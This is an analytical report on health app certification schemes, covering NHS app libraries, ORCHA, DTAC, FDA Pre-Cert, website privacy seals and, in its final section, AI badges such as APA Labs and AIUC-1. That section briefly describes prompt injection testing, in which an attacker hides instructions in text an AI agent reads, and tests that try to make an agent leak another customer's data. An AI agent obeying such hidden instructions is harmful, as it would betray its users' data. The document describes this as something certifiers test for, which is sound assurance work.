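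Apps that leaked data appear to have stayed in the library for well over a year. Huckvale and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the library 16 months after drawing their sample. The BBC reported that the leakiest apps were gone by the time the study was published in September 2015. If the library removed them because of the researchers' report, it had listed each one for at least 16 months.

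The researchers did not name the apps, according to The Independent's *Health apps approved by NHS 'may put users at risk'*, so users could not tell whether they had one of them. Researchers have good reason to withhold names while a fault is unfixed, but the library could have published the list once it had removed the apps. Bailiwick Express' *NHS remove several health apps from their library* reports that NHS Choices, which hosted the library, instead said it had reviewed the remaining apps and found them all clinically safe and compliant with the Data Protection Act. This was not very reassuring, because the library had made the same promise about the apps it had just removed.

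The whole library closed three weeks after the study came out. Only two of the roughly 230 apps it had held that summer moved to the NHS's new mental health library, according to The Register's *Shonky securo-nightmare NHS apps library finally binned*. An NHS spokeswoman said the closure had nothing to do with the study. That may be true, since the mental health library had opened in March as a trial of a stricter model. A spokesman also said that the scheme did not formally "accredit" apps, which is hard to reconcile with the "NHS stamp of approval" that NHS England had advertised in 2013.

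Digital Health News reported that NHS Choices wrote to the owners of listed apps asking them to remove any logos, links or references to the library. This left removing the badge to the owners, who had the least reason to do it. On the day the library closed, medConfidential noted that My Sex Doctor, an advice app for teenagers that had already lost its listing, was still claiming NHS endorsement. Some developers also seem not to have known that the library was a trial. Dan Bladon, co-founder of two listed apps, wrote on Twitter that it "was apparently in beta and is now closing".

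### Removals from the second library

In March 2018 the second library dropped Babylon and Now GP, two private services for online GP consultations. NHS England told Digital Health News that the library was still in public testing and would keep changing. HSJ's *Controversial private GP services removed from NHS app library* gives a more informative explanation, reporting that NHS England no longer thought it appropriate to promote non-NHS services. A third app, Sugar Smart, seemed to disappear at the same time but had apparently only changed its name.

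Someone browsing the library could not have distinguished these cases from the removal of a dangerous app. A reader commenting on the news noted that the library's website didn't mention any changes, and asked how people who had downloaded a removed app would find out. The question mattered more as the library grew. Hunt (2019), in *NHS Apps Library*, reports well over 100,000 visits in January 2019. About 15% of visitors went on to an app store, where the NHS could no longer track them.

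The largest removal of individual apps followed the library's own review. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, assessors checked all 70 listed apps against it. NHS Digital's *Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) Annual Report and Accounts 2018-19* (2019) reports that they approved 56, required immediate action on the other 14, and later removed ten of those. The makers had until March 2019 to supply the missing information, HSJ reports, so the library kept recommending these apps for about ten months after the law changed. Six of the ten belonged to Public Health England, a government agency. One was Couch to 5K, a running app with half a million downloads on Google Play alone.

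It isn't clear that any of the ten apps mishandled data. Public Health England said Couch to 5K complied with the GDPR, and NHS Digital said the apps had had no data protection issues before the new law. The makers had failed to satisfy the assessors. Withdrawing a certificate for lack of evidence is reasonable, but a runner who heard that the NHS had dropped Couch to 5K over data protection would probably conclude that it was leaking data.

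An app can also become unsafe because nobody maintains it. Health Help Now directed patients in north-west London to local services and gave health advice. In 2020 the local NHS decided to delete it because it no longer had the money to promote the app or the clinicians to check its content. According to Digital Health News, the NHS's consultation had found that a "lack of clinical oversight rendered the app clinically unsafe". A reader commented under the article that the NHS library had last reviewed the app in April 2018 and did not plan to review it again until April 2021. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, the reviews were too far apart to catch the decline.

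The second library closed largely because assessment had become a bottleneck. NHSX (2019), the unit then responsible for NHS technology policy, called the central process "cumbersome" and admitted that the NHS could not review hundreds of products quickly enough. It wanted outside assessors to do the work but planned to keep the library. In *Streamlining digital health technology assessments*, which announced the first version of the DTAC questionnaire in 2020, Harkins and Joyce also planned to keep it, but the library closed the following year. The NHS notice explained that clinical policy teams would now choose apps and link to them from relevant pages. The notice didn't give a fault as the reason for the closure or tell people whether they could still rely on the apps approved earlier.

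### Why a certificate ages

An assessor examines one version of an app, and the developer may release another a week later with new features and new faults. Many apps also contain components from other companies, for example to count users or show advertisements. A developer can add one in an update that looks like a routine bug fix, and the app may then start sending data to a company the assessor has never heard of.

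Some changes don't alter the app's version number. The maker can change how its server handles data without updating the app on the phone. A new owner can rewrite the privacy policy and find new uses for records that people entered under the old one. The GDPR review followed a change in the law and didn't depend on any change to the apps.

An app's disappearance is the easiest change to measure. Larsen, Nicholas and Christensen (2016), in *Quantifying App Store Dynamics*, searched the Australian Android and iPhone stores daily from 19 January to 21 September 2015. When an app dropped out of the search results, their script looked up its unique identifier to check whether it had left the store or only become less popular. Among apps relevant to depression, one disappeared every 2.9 days on average.

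Two later reviews of other kinds of apps found similar losses. In *Smartphone Apps for Smoking Cessation*, reviewers rated 228 apps for a public database, then dropped 71 because they no longer worked. *Stress Management Apps* checked the app stores again two years after its first search. The last column of the table converts each result to a yearly rate, assuming apps disappear at a steady pace.

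| Type of app | Apps | Period | Gone by the end | Approximate yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 347 | 246 days | 25% | 35% |
| Smoking | 228 | 16 months | 31% | 24% |
| Stress | 121 | Two years | 38% | 21% |

At these rates, between 38% and 57% of apps would disappear before a two-year certificate like Happtique's ran out. Certified apps may last longer, because a maker who applies for a certificate is probably more committed than most. An app's disappearance doesn't mean it was bad, since developers sometimes stop paying for their store account. But people may keep using an abandoned app that no longer gets security fixes, and an old certificate would falsely reassure them.

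Apps that stay in the store and change are a bigger problem for a certifier, but there is much less about them in these studies. Ten of the 75 stress apps still available after two years had started charging even for their basic version, a change that is much easier to notice than a new tracker.

### How often assessors look again

ORCHA says it tests every app in its libraries once a year and again after an update. People can still download the app while they wait for the new review, although ORCHA recommends that they don't. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside therefore overstates the effect of re-testing when it tells residents, in *New health and care apps platform launched across Cheshire and Merseyside*, that it keeps all the apps "always up to date". The average age of ORCHA's reviews in Carlo and colleagues' comparison is consistent with a yearly cycle, so ORCHA does seem to review apps fairly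 often.

ORCHA's criteria change too. ORCHA announced that when it introduced the sixth version of its review, it kept only apps that scored over 65% on the new criteria. An app could therefore lose its place without getting worse. ORCHA now also sells its badge as a subscription, with what it describes as continuous monitoring. A subscription can pay for repeated checks, which a one-off fee cannot. But presumably a badge can also lapse because the maker stopped paying, and the public needs to be able to tell this from a failed review.

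DTAC, the questionnaire that NHS buyers now use, leaves it to makers and buyers to keep assessments current. Under the rules that took effect in 2026, NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* requires the maker to keep an up-to-date form and supporting documents for each version of its product. The buyer records which version it assessed and must have a process for reassessing anything that expires or that an upgrade changes. The guidance sets no fixed interval for reassessment.

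Tying each assessment to a version is better than issuing a badge with no version, but every hospital has to notice the upgrade and find staff to review it. If one hospital finds a fault, the guidance provides no shared certificate to withdraw for the others. NHS England does not endorse any outside certification for DTAC. techUK's *Event roundup* (2026) reports that officials told a webinar in March 2026 that it was a misconception to see DTAC as a "badge". They are considering a certification scheme and an online repository of completed forms, which would at least give everyone the same record to correct.

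DTAC also covers only products that health and care organizations use or recommend, so it does not protect patients who find other apps in a store.

The ISO label still has no settled rule for reassessment. The three-year limit in the label's founding document, published by CEN (2021), applied to the specification, not to the labels issued under it. Repeating the full review for each version of an app with monthly updates would take about 105 hours of an assessor's time a year, at the pace of the five-country trial. A workable rule would have to identify which updates matter, and the assessor would then depend on the maker to report them honestly.

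### Certifying the developer instead of the app

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried to avoid this problem by certifying the company. It reasoned that a developer with good processes would produce good updates, so it would not need to examine each one. The FDA announced its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. That September it chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

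The plan began with an "excellence appraisal" of the company. The FDA would look for evidence of patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture", meaning the company looked for problems before users reported them. A company that passed would receive one of two levels of precertification, depending on its track record.

The company's level and the product's risk would determine how much review the product needed. Some lower-risk software could go on sale without prior review. Riskier software would get a faster, "streamlined" review, since the FDA would already know how the company worked. In return, companies would monitor their products in use and share the data, so Pre-Cert relied much more on surveillance than ordinary device approval does.

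In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA to question its legal authority for the programme and ask how it would measure excellence. The second question was harder to answer, because assessors already struggle to agree on whether an app is easy to use, and a company's culture is surely more difficult to score. A company with an excellent record can also release a bad product, particularly in a field that is new to it.

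Companies change as well. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, while the pilot was still running, and Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. A certificate for the developer would have needed its own rules for reassessment after a sale, redundancies or the departure of staff who had impressed the appraisers.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 without putting the scheme into operation. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach would need new legislation. Under existing law, the FDA had to run the pilot through its De Novo pathway, which is for new types of low- and moderate-risk devices. That left few suitable products to test. The FDA also could not reserve the resulting device categories for companies in the pilot.

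The pilot therefore didn't establish whether companies that pass an appraisal release safer updates than those that don't, which was its most important question. It showed that the FDA lacked the legal power to run such a scheme, but that is not evidence that the idea was wrong. In December 2022, Congress took a narrower approach and allowed device makers to get specified future changes approved in advance. The regulator still assesses the product rather than the company, but this only works for changes the maker can foresee. Germany's new certificate for makers' update processes is closer to Pre-Cert, although it covers only security.

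### Failed entry checks or working surveillance?

A removal may show that the entry check missed a fault, or that a later check caught a new one. For the first NHS library, the evidence suggests that the entry checks were bad. The apps that Huckvale and colleagues tested already had faults four months after the library opened, which left little time for good apps to deteriorate. Kvetch's problems lay in its basic idea, so they were present when it entered the library. Surveillance also worked badly, because outsiders had to find these faults and the library was slow to act once they had.

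The GDPR review is the best evidence that surveillance worked in the second library. Assessors checked every app, set a deadline and enforced it against a government agency. But they were responding to a new law that everyone knew was coming, so the review doesn't show that they would have noticed if a single app had started leaking passwords in an ordinary month. Most of the German directory's removals also followed a known event, a deadline set in advance for providing evidence.

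The number of apps a scheme removes is a poor measure of its entry checks or its surveillance. A scheme may remove none because it chose its apps well or because it never checked them again. The count for the NHS libraries would also include Babylon, which left for policy reasons.

Better records would let someone tell the two explanations apart. If a certifier kept a copy of each version it approved, that copy could be tested when a fault came to light. If the approved version had the fault, the entry check had missed it. Otherwise, an update had introduced it. A copy of the app would not be enough for faults on servers, so the certifier would also need the results of its original server tests. It should also record who reported the fault and when, how long the removal took, and how many routine checks found nothing.

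These records would still leave out faults that nobody had found. To estimate how many faulty apps were missed, the certifier and an outside team could test the same apps without sharing their results. Suppose the certifier finds 20 faulty apps and the outside team finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The certifier has caught 12 of the outside team's 30, or 40%. If it catches the same share of all faulty apps, the 20 it found are 40% of a total of about 50. The two teams found 38 different faulty apps between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number could well be higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

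## Did certification change what developers built or what people used?

Certification changed behaviour most clearly when it brought payment. In Germany, where insurers pay for listed apps, manufacturers submitted trials and patients used the apps in large numbers. Where developers got only a badge, there is little evidence that apps improved or that many people noticed the badge. Experiments suggest that a label could influence doctors and patients if they saw it. Privacy seals for websites show that a lax scheme can attract worse-than-average applicants.

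### Selection, improvement and steering

A certification scheme can raise quality in three ways. Better apps may apply and pass (selection), developers may fix their apps to pass (improvement), or users may move to certified apps (steering).

Identifying good apps helps users only if someone uses the certification badge to choose between apps. But if a developer improves an app to pass a review, such as by encrypting its traffic, every user benefits, including those who have never heard of the scheme.

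A comparison of certified and uncertified apps cannot show how much of the difference comes from certification improving apps and how much from it selecting apps that were already better. Separating the two requires the scores from the apps' first submissions. Suppose certified apps average 70 points and other apps 60. If the certified apps averaged 69 when first submitted, selection accounts for nine points of the gap and improvement for one. If they averaged 61, selection accounts for one point and improvement for nine.

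| Effect | Comparison that would detect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | First submissions against similar apps whose developers never applied | Assessors who know which apps are which |
| Improvement | The same apps before and after assessment, alongside apps still waiting for theirs | Developers who get better at filling in the form |
| Steering | Real downloads or prescriptions when a random half of users see the badge | Intentions that people don't act on |

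A scheme with a backlog could measure improvement cheaply by choosing at random which apps to assess first. The apps still waiting would show how much apps improve without being assessed. Huckvale and colleagues' study of the NHS apps had no such comparison, so it cannot measure any of the three effects.

### The websites that applied for privacy seals

The closest test of selection comes from website privacy seals. From the late 1990s, commercial sites could pay TRUSTe or BBBOnline for a seal to display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with seals deserved more trust than other sites, and suspected they deserved less. If a certifier barely checks its applicants, untrustworthy sites can get a seal easily and may want one more than honest sites do, a problem economists call adverse selection.

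Edelman took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists.

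| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. By these figures, TRUSTe's seal was on 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal, although about 95% of the sites that carried it were trustworthy.

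The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test than simple pages do.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy as their number grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no record of sites' earlier behaviour, so he judged every year's members by their recent behaviour. A site that became untrustworthy in 2005 would therefore be counted as untrustworthy in the 2000 figure.

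Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but a bigger problem with his evidence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's website seal did not cover. Maxmoolah, a certified site, offered "free" gifts, and signing up with a single address brought 485 emails a week. TRUSTe's rules set no limit on the number of emails, so a site could send that many and keep its seal. Edelman answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. His figures are good evidence that the seal misled people about how safe a site was, but much weaker evidence that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules.

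TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Even if these self-reported figures are accurate, they don't contradict Edelman's, because a site can reword its privacy policy to pass and still be worse than average. In that case, TRUSTe would have improved sites somewhat but failed to select the better ones.

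BBBOnline did better, but its advantage is uncertain. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy. If members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been, and chance alone would have produced three or fewer about 7% of the time. In Edelman's analysis of sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate suggests that BBBOnline members were less trustworthy than other sites, but this result isn't statistically significant either.

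### Better disclosure on sites with seals

A smaller study, however, found that sites with seals were more likely to disclose their use of cookies and what they did with the data. *Privacy in E-Commerce* (Sunder, Maier and Jamal, 2002) examined 100 high-traffic American websites, 34 of which carried a seal. The researchers used software to detect cookies, the small files that let a site track its visitors, and compared the results with each site's privacy policy.

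The researchers also registered at the sites under two names, agreeing to marketing under one and refusing it under the other where the site allowed it. They then counted the emails for 26 weeks. A few sites, none of which had a seal, passed the researchers' details on to others. The researchers concluded in the magazine Regulation (2003) that looking for a seal was an effective way to avoid such sites.

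The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If five of the 100 sites had leaked data, there would be about a 12% chance that all five lacked a seal, even if seals and leaks were unrelated. The gain in disclosure is more believable, but the sites that applied may already have been open about their practices.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The certifiers had rules about disclosure, and sites with seals disclosed more. TRUSTe had no rules about spyware or email volume, and its members did worse on both. The samples also differ, since well-known sites around 2001 probably had more to lose from a scandal than the smaller sites that joined TRUSTe later. For health apps, this suggests that a badge is most likely to go with good behaviour on what the certifier checks, and that users should not assume anything about the rest.

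### When the applicant pays

Both certifiers charged the sites they assessed. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman points out that a certifier earned a fee only if it approved a site. He found a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. The company had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

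TRUSTe's need to please applicants seems to have affected the design of its badge too. According to a history quoted by the consultancy Galexia (2008), TRUSTe first planned three icons to show whether a site's privacy policy was good, acceptable or bad. No site wanted to display the bad one, so TRUSTe switched to a single seal for every member. The ISO label for health apps, which runs from A to E, could have the same problem, because a developer whose app gets a D has no reason to display the grade unless the law requires it.

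In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised on its website, and that it had misrepresented itself as a non-profit after becoming a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). In March 2015 the FTC approved the final order, which prohibits the company from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

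TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, expressed regret but said the company had carried out most of its reviews. That is plausible. If membership had stayed at about 1,550, nearly 11,000 reviews would have fallen due over those seven years, and 1,000 missed reviews would be roughly a tenth of them. But visitors to a site could not tell whether TRUSTe had missed its review.

Fees do not fully explain this, because BBBOnline also charged applicants, up to $7,000 a year, and its members were no worse than other sites overall. It differed from TRUSTe mainly in how it admitted members. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. Strict entry also limited how many sites BBBOnline certified. It had issued only 631 certificates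 and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy programme to new ones.

Liz Ashall-Payne, founder and chief executive of the health app certifier ORCHA, wrote in a HealthLeaders column that ORCHA consistently fails around 80% of the apps it assesses. She has an interest in a high figure, because the more bad apps there are, the more reason people have to buy ORCHA's services. In ORCHA's published data, more than half of the mental health apps scored below the pass mark, which partly supports her claim.

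The remaining difference may depend on what counts as failing. ORCHA announced that its badge would go to apps with an overall score above 65%, whereas the American framework it helped develop requires 65% in each of three areas. More apps fail the second test because one weak area is enough. Whatever the true failure rate, it measures only how many apps ORCHA turned down, not whether their developers fixed anything afterwards.

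### Did developers fix their apps in order to pass?

The most direct evidence of improvement comes from interviews with the developers of the 24 apps in the ISO label's five-country trial. Frey and colleagues report that five of the 24 called the assessment a valuable learning experience that showed them how to measure and improve their app's quality, and that one company had set up an internal quality management system as a result. Far more, 16, expected the label to help with marketing and trust.

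These interviews probably miss some of the improvement, because they took place before the developers received their results and could fix what the assessors found. On the other hand, a member of the project team conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged polite answers. A new quality system also doesn't necessarily make an app better, and nobody measured the apps again.

The second NHS library's GDPR review is a rare case where the same apps went through two checks. Four of the apps that needed action stayed in the library, so their makers presumably supplied what was missing. They may have changed how their apps handled data or only written better documents.

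Security fixes were more visible when outsiders found the faults, as with the quick repairs to MyNetDiary and Novego. This suggests that developers will fix a specific fault quickly once someone shows it to them, but questionnaires rarely reveal specific faults.

ORCHA's yearly re-reviews could provide better evidence, because they score the same apps more than once. But scores could rise without the software improving, because ORCHA has changed its criteria over time, weak apps may leave the market between reviews, and a developer can gain points by publishing a previously missing statement. The most convincing comparison would use only questions that stayed the same and count changes in the software separately from changes in the paperwork.

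### What developers want from a certificate

Developers seem to value a certificate mainly for the customers it brings. Frey, Leigh and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, tested this with discrete choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between two made-up options so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters to them. The participants were 41 employees of app companies and 46 people from hospitals, health authorities and insurers. They chose between assessments that their organization might buy, so the experiments did not measure how patients choose apps.

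Developers cared most about whether a good result would get their app into clinical guidelines and lead to reimbursement or procurement. This accounted for 40% of the weight in their choices, compared with 18% for price and 5% for the hours of work involved. On average, they would pay an extra €9,020 for an assessment that offered it, but only about €3,050 for one that put the score in app stores and let it affect search results.

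The researchers also predicted how many developers would choose to have an app assessed. The prediction was 12% with the least attractive version of every feature, 49% with middling versions and 89% with the best. These predictions probably overstate demand, because the team recruited partly through its own contacts and 93% of the developers already thought an outside assessment would benefit their company.

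None of the features in the developers' experiment described how thorough or accurate the assessment was, so the study cannot show whether developers would choose a strict assessor over a lenient one that offered the same benefits. The buyers' version also left out thoroughness and accuracy, but it did include how often the assessor would recheck an app. Buyers gave this the least weight of all the features, at 8%, which is worrying because apps change so often.

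In the trial of the ISO label, 24 developers finished and 20 others who had agreed to take part dropped out. Only three of the 20 left after they had started to gather their documents, and many left before they had seen the guidance. The trial also offered no label, so developers had nothing to gain in the market by finishing. The dropouts are therefore better evidence that developers need an incentive than that the assessment filters out bad apps.

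### Experiments with labels

Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence that certification steers people's choices, although they measure what people say they would do. Biliunaite, van Gestel and colleagues (2024), in *Value of a quality label and European healthcare professionals’ willingness to recommend*, gave 116 clinicians short descriptions of a patient and a type of app. A randomly chosen group also saw the ISO label. On a scale from 1 to 7, clinicians' average willingness to recommend such an app was 5.46 with the label and 4.81 without it.

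That is a moderate effect, about half the usual spread between clinicians. It was similar for all three types of app and for richer and poorer patients, so the label did not widen the gap between them. With or without the label, clinicians were less willing to recommend apps to poorer patients.

The effect is likely to be smaller in practice, for several reasons. The label group first read an explanation of the label's purpose and looked at examples, which a busy doctor may never do. The study recruited fewer clinicians than planned, and one of its authors leads work on the label. Of the clinicians who had ever recommended an app, nearly half did so less than once a month, so a label would have few chances to influence them. The experiment was about high-quality apps, so it doesn't show whether a bad grade would put clinicians off, which matters just as much for patients' safety.

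Members of the public may respond similarly. *Developing a Health App Quality Report for CEN-ISO/TS 82304-2* refers to two studies that were unpublished at the time. In one, with 1,105 participants, the label made people more likely to say they would download an app. In the other, with 789 participants, it helped people pick the right app.

A checklist can make people more cautious, the opposite of a label's effect. In *Quality Awareness and Its Influence on the Evaluation of App Meta-Information*, physicians judged app descriptions, worked through nine quality principles and then judged the descriptions again. In one group of 220, the number of "sufficient" verdicts fell from 101 to 54. Both groups worked through the principles, so some of the drop may be due simply to judging the descriptions a second time. The result still somewhat supports the idea that education can protect users, at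 least against faults visible in a description.

Supporters of the ISO label point to the EU energy label on household appliances. *Towards the labelling of health apps in the EU* (Wilson and Molnar, 2024) reports that 93% of consumers recognised the energy label in 2019 and 79% took it into account when buying. These figures are self-reported, but such wide recognition is still impressive. However, the energy label is compulsory, so shoppers can compare every fridge in the shop. A voluntary app label would appear on only a few apps, probably those with good grades, and users could not tell whether an app without one had done badly or had never applied.

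Wilson and Molnar describe workshops whose participants favoured a gradual move towards a compulsory label. In the choice experiments, 80% of the health system representatives and 59% of the developers wanted to require app makers to display their results or state that nobody had assessed the app.

### How few apps and users the schemes reach

Outside experiments, people rarely see a quality mark when they choose an app. *Relevance of Trust Marks and CE Labels in German-Language Store Descriptions* counted the marks mentioned in the store descriptions of 8,767 German-language health apps. Only 41 apps mentioned any, and 34 of those had the CE mark for medical devices, leaving seven for all the other quality marks, although the search identified 13 different seals. Some developers may have put a badge in a screenshot instead of the text, but probably too few to change this finding.

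Few people visited the rating sites. Carlo and colleagues compared the sites' web traffic from November 2018 to January 2019. PsyberGuide had the most visits, with 68,041, followed by ORCHA with 40,527 and MindTools.io with 22,780. By comparison, the brain training app Peak had 42 million downloads.

Peak's downloads had accumulated over years, so monthly figures give a fairer comparison. Peak had about 20 million active users a month on Apple devices alone, roughly 900 times PsyberGuide's monthly visits. A doctor who visits PsyberGuide once may pass the advice on to many patients, but even that could hardly make up a difference that large.

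The second NHS library reached more people, and some of its visitors went on to an app store. Outside Germany, this is the closest thing to direct evidence that certification influenced which apps people used, but it doesn't show how many of those visitors would have found the same app anyway. If expert scores influenced the market as a whole, apps with higher scores should have more downloads, but Hyzy and colleagues found no link between the two.

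Supply is limited too. The median library holds only 45 products, and assessments like the ISO label's are slow to add more because each takes about nine hours for the assessor and another nine for the developer. In the ISO trial, a quarter of the developers who reported their time needed more than 27 hours. That is a lot for a start-up, and 20 of the 24 apps came from companies with fewer than 50 employees.

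A certifier can protect most users without assessing every app, because a small number of apps have most of the downloads. Assessing the 1,000 most popular apps would take less than 9,000 hours, the work of five to six full-time assessors for a year. By 2019, ORCHA had reviewed 22 of the 25 most downloaded mental health apps, and PsyberGuide had reviewed 19. Those apps had tens of millions of users, but most of those users probably never saw a review.

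## What do today's AI badges and audits check?

Most AI badges available in late 2026 cover either a single product or how an organization manages its AI, and hardly any cover a model itself. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, depends partly on repeated tests of how a product behaves. But the company that runs those tests also writes the standard and sells insurance for certified agents. In the United States, Illinois now requires outside audits of the largest AI developers, while the federal government relies on voluntary promises.

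### The APA Labs badge

The American Psychological Association's APA Labs Digital Badge is the most direct application of health app certification to AI chatbots. It has bronze, silver and gold levels, and the British app reviewer ORCHA helps with the assessments. Spichak (2026) interviewed Tanya Carlson, the managing director of APA Labs, about how the badge works in *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*.

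Companies apply voluntarily. Experts from the association and ORCHA evaluate the product on criteria such as safety, data protection and usability, then send the company a preliminary judgement and a gap analysis showing how the product scored and why. If the company accepts the judgement, an internal panel does a final review. A company that wants a higher badge can fix the gaps before APA Labs publishes anything.

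Carlson did not believe any applicant had ultimately failed to earn a badge. ORCHA's chief executive says ORCHA fails around 80% of the apps it assesses. APA Labs' applicants volunteer and can keep improving until they pass, so the difference doesn't prove that APA Labs is lenient. If their products improved, the pass rate is the "big win" Carlson calls it. But some companies may have improved only their documents. APA Labs could find out, because it has each product's initial score.

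Carlson also said that the badge only signals that a product sufficiently matches APA Labs' own criteria, and is not an endorsement, an accreditation or a certification. But a signal that a product matches set criteria is close to what certification ordinarily means, and Spichak's article uses the word. The NHS made a similar distinction when it closed its first app library. Someone choosing a chatbot will probably still take a gold badge from a psychologists' association as a recommendation.

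For products that use AI, the assessors look at how the product uses it, what risks that creates and what the developer should do about them. Carlson mentioned red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but did not say whether the assessors do this themselves or check that the developer has done it. A developer's word would be weak evidence because, by Carlson's account, some developers who build on open models think they know more about what is "under hood" than they do.

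Carlson, the scheme's managing director, is also concerned that people are turning to AI tools that weren't designed for mental health. Makers of general chatbots have little reason to apply for a mental health badge, so the scheme probably doesn't cover them.

### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks such as writing code or making purchases. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, from security to effects on society.

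*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the AIUC-1 assessment process. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The first step is to decide which of the vendor's agents to assess. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and technical safeguards and helps the vendor close them. Next, AIUC tests the agent against realistic threats, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Most organizations need four to eight weeks to complete the process.

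These tests can find faults that a questionnaire would miss. For example, a tester might try to make a customer service agent reveal another customer's details, much as the hackers opened other people's records in the German health apps.

But AIUC-1 doesn't require a test for every control. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some controls that require a third party to test for harmful outputs at least every three months. For the gravest risks, cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, the same guide lists only a requirement that the vendor "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. A vendor can therefore earn the badge by having its system tested for everyday failures but only documenting its guardrails against the worst ones.

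The outside auditor mostly checks the vendor's processes. One auditor, the British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German security office with the same initials), says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it assesses a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC, which has more at stake in the scheme than the auditor, checks how the agent behaves.

### What 900 tests can show

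KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn the certificate. The certificate covers a single product, an agent platform called aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. KPMG named some of the things tested, including hallucinations (invented answers) and prompt injection, but did not report how often the agent failed or what changed as a result.

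Even with a perfect score, the agent could still fail in use. Suppose it passed 900 out of 900 tests, and the tests were a random sample of what it faces in use. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 300. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail about 33 times a day. The real rate might be much lower, because testers choose difficult cases, or higher, if users or attackers do things the testers did not think of.

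The certificate does not cover KPMG's other AI systems or the rest of its business. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, according to Zeltser, so vendors can choose which systems to submit and which tools and data flows the audit will cover. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent and model versions the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" may not cover the one they use.

AIUC retests certified agents every quarter, while ORCHA reviews apps yearly. A harmful change made at a random time would go untested for about six weeks on average under AIUC's schedule, compared with six months under ORCHA's. But AIUC's certificate reflects only the annual audit, so an agent could do badly on a retest and still have a valid badge. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

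Some badge holders also appear in a public list. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a registry of cloud and AI providers' security controls, announced in June that companies already in the registry could add the AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings. This makes certified vendors easier to find, but the trustmark does not show which tests an agent did worst on. The alliance contributed to the standard, so it is not a neutral observer.

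### The same company writes, tests and insures

Zeltser's biggest concern is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor also chooses its own auditor, so audit firms have a reason to seem quick and easy. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings came out too high.

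AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. TRUSTe had no such direct stake when a website with its privacy seal sent people hundreds of emails. But this incentive only applies to agents that AIUC insures and to harm that leads to a claim. If an agent gives bad advice to thousands of people who never find out, the insurer pays nothing.

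In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's general controls for handling customers' data. SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to AI agents.

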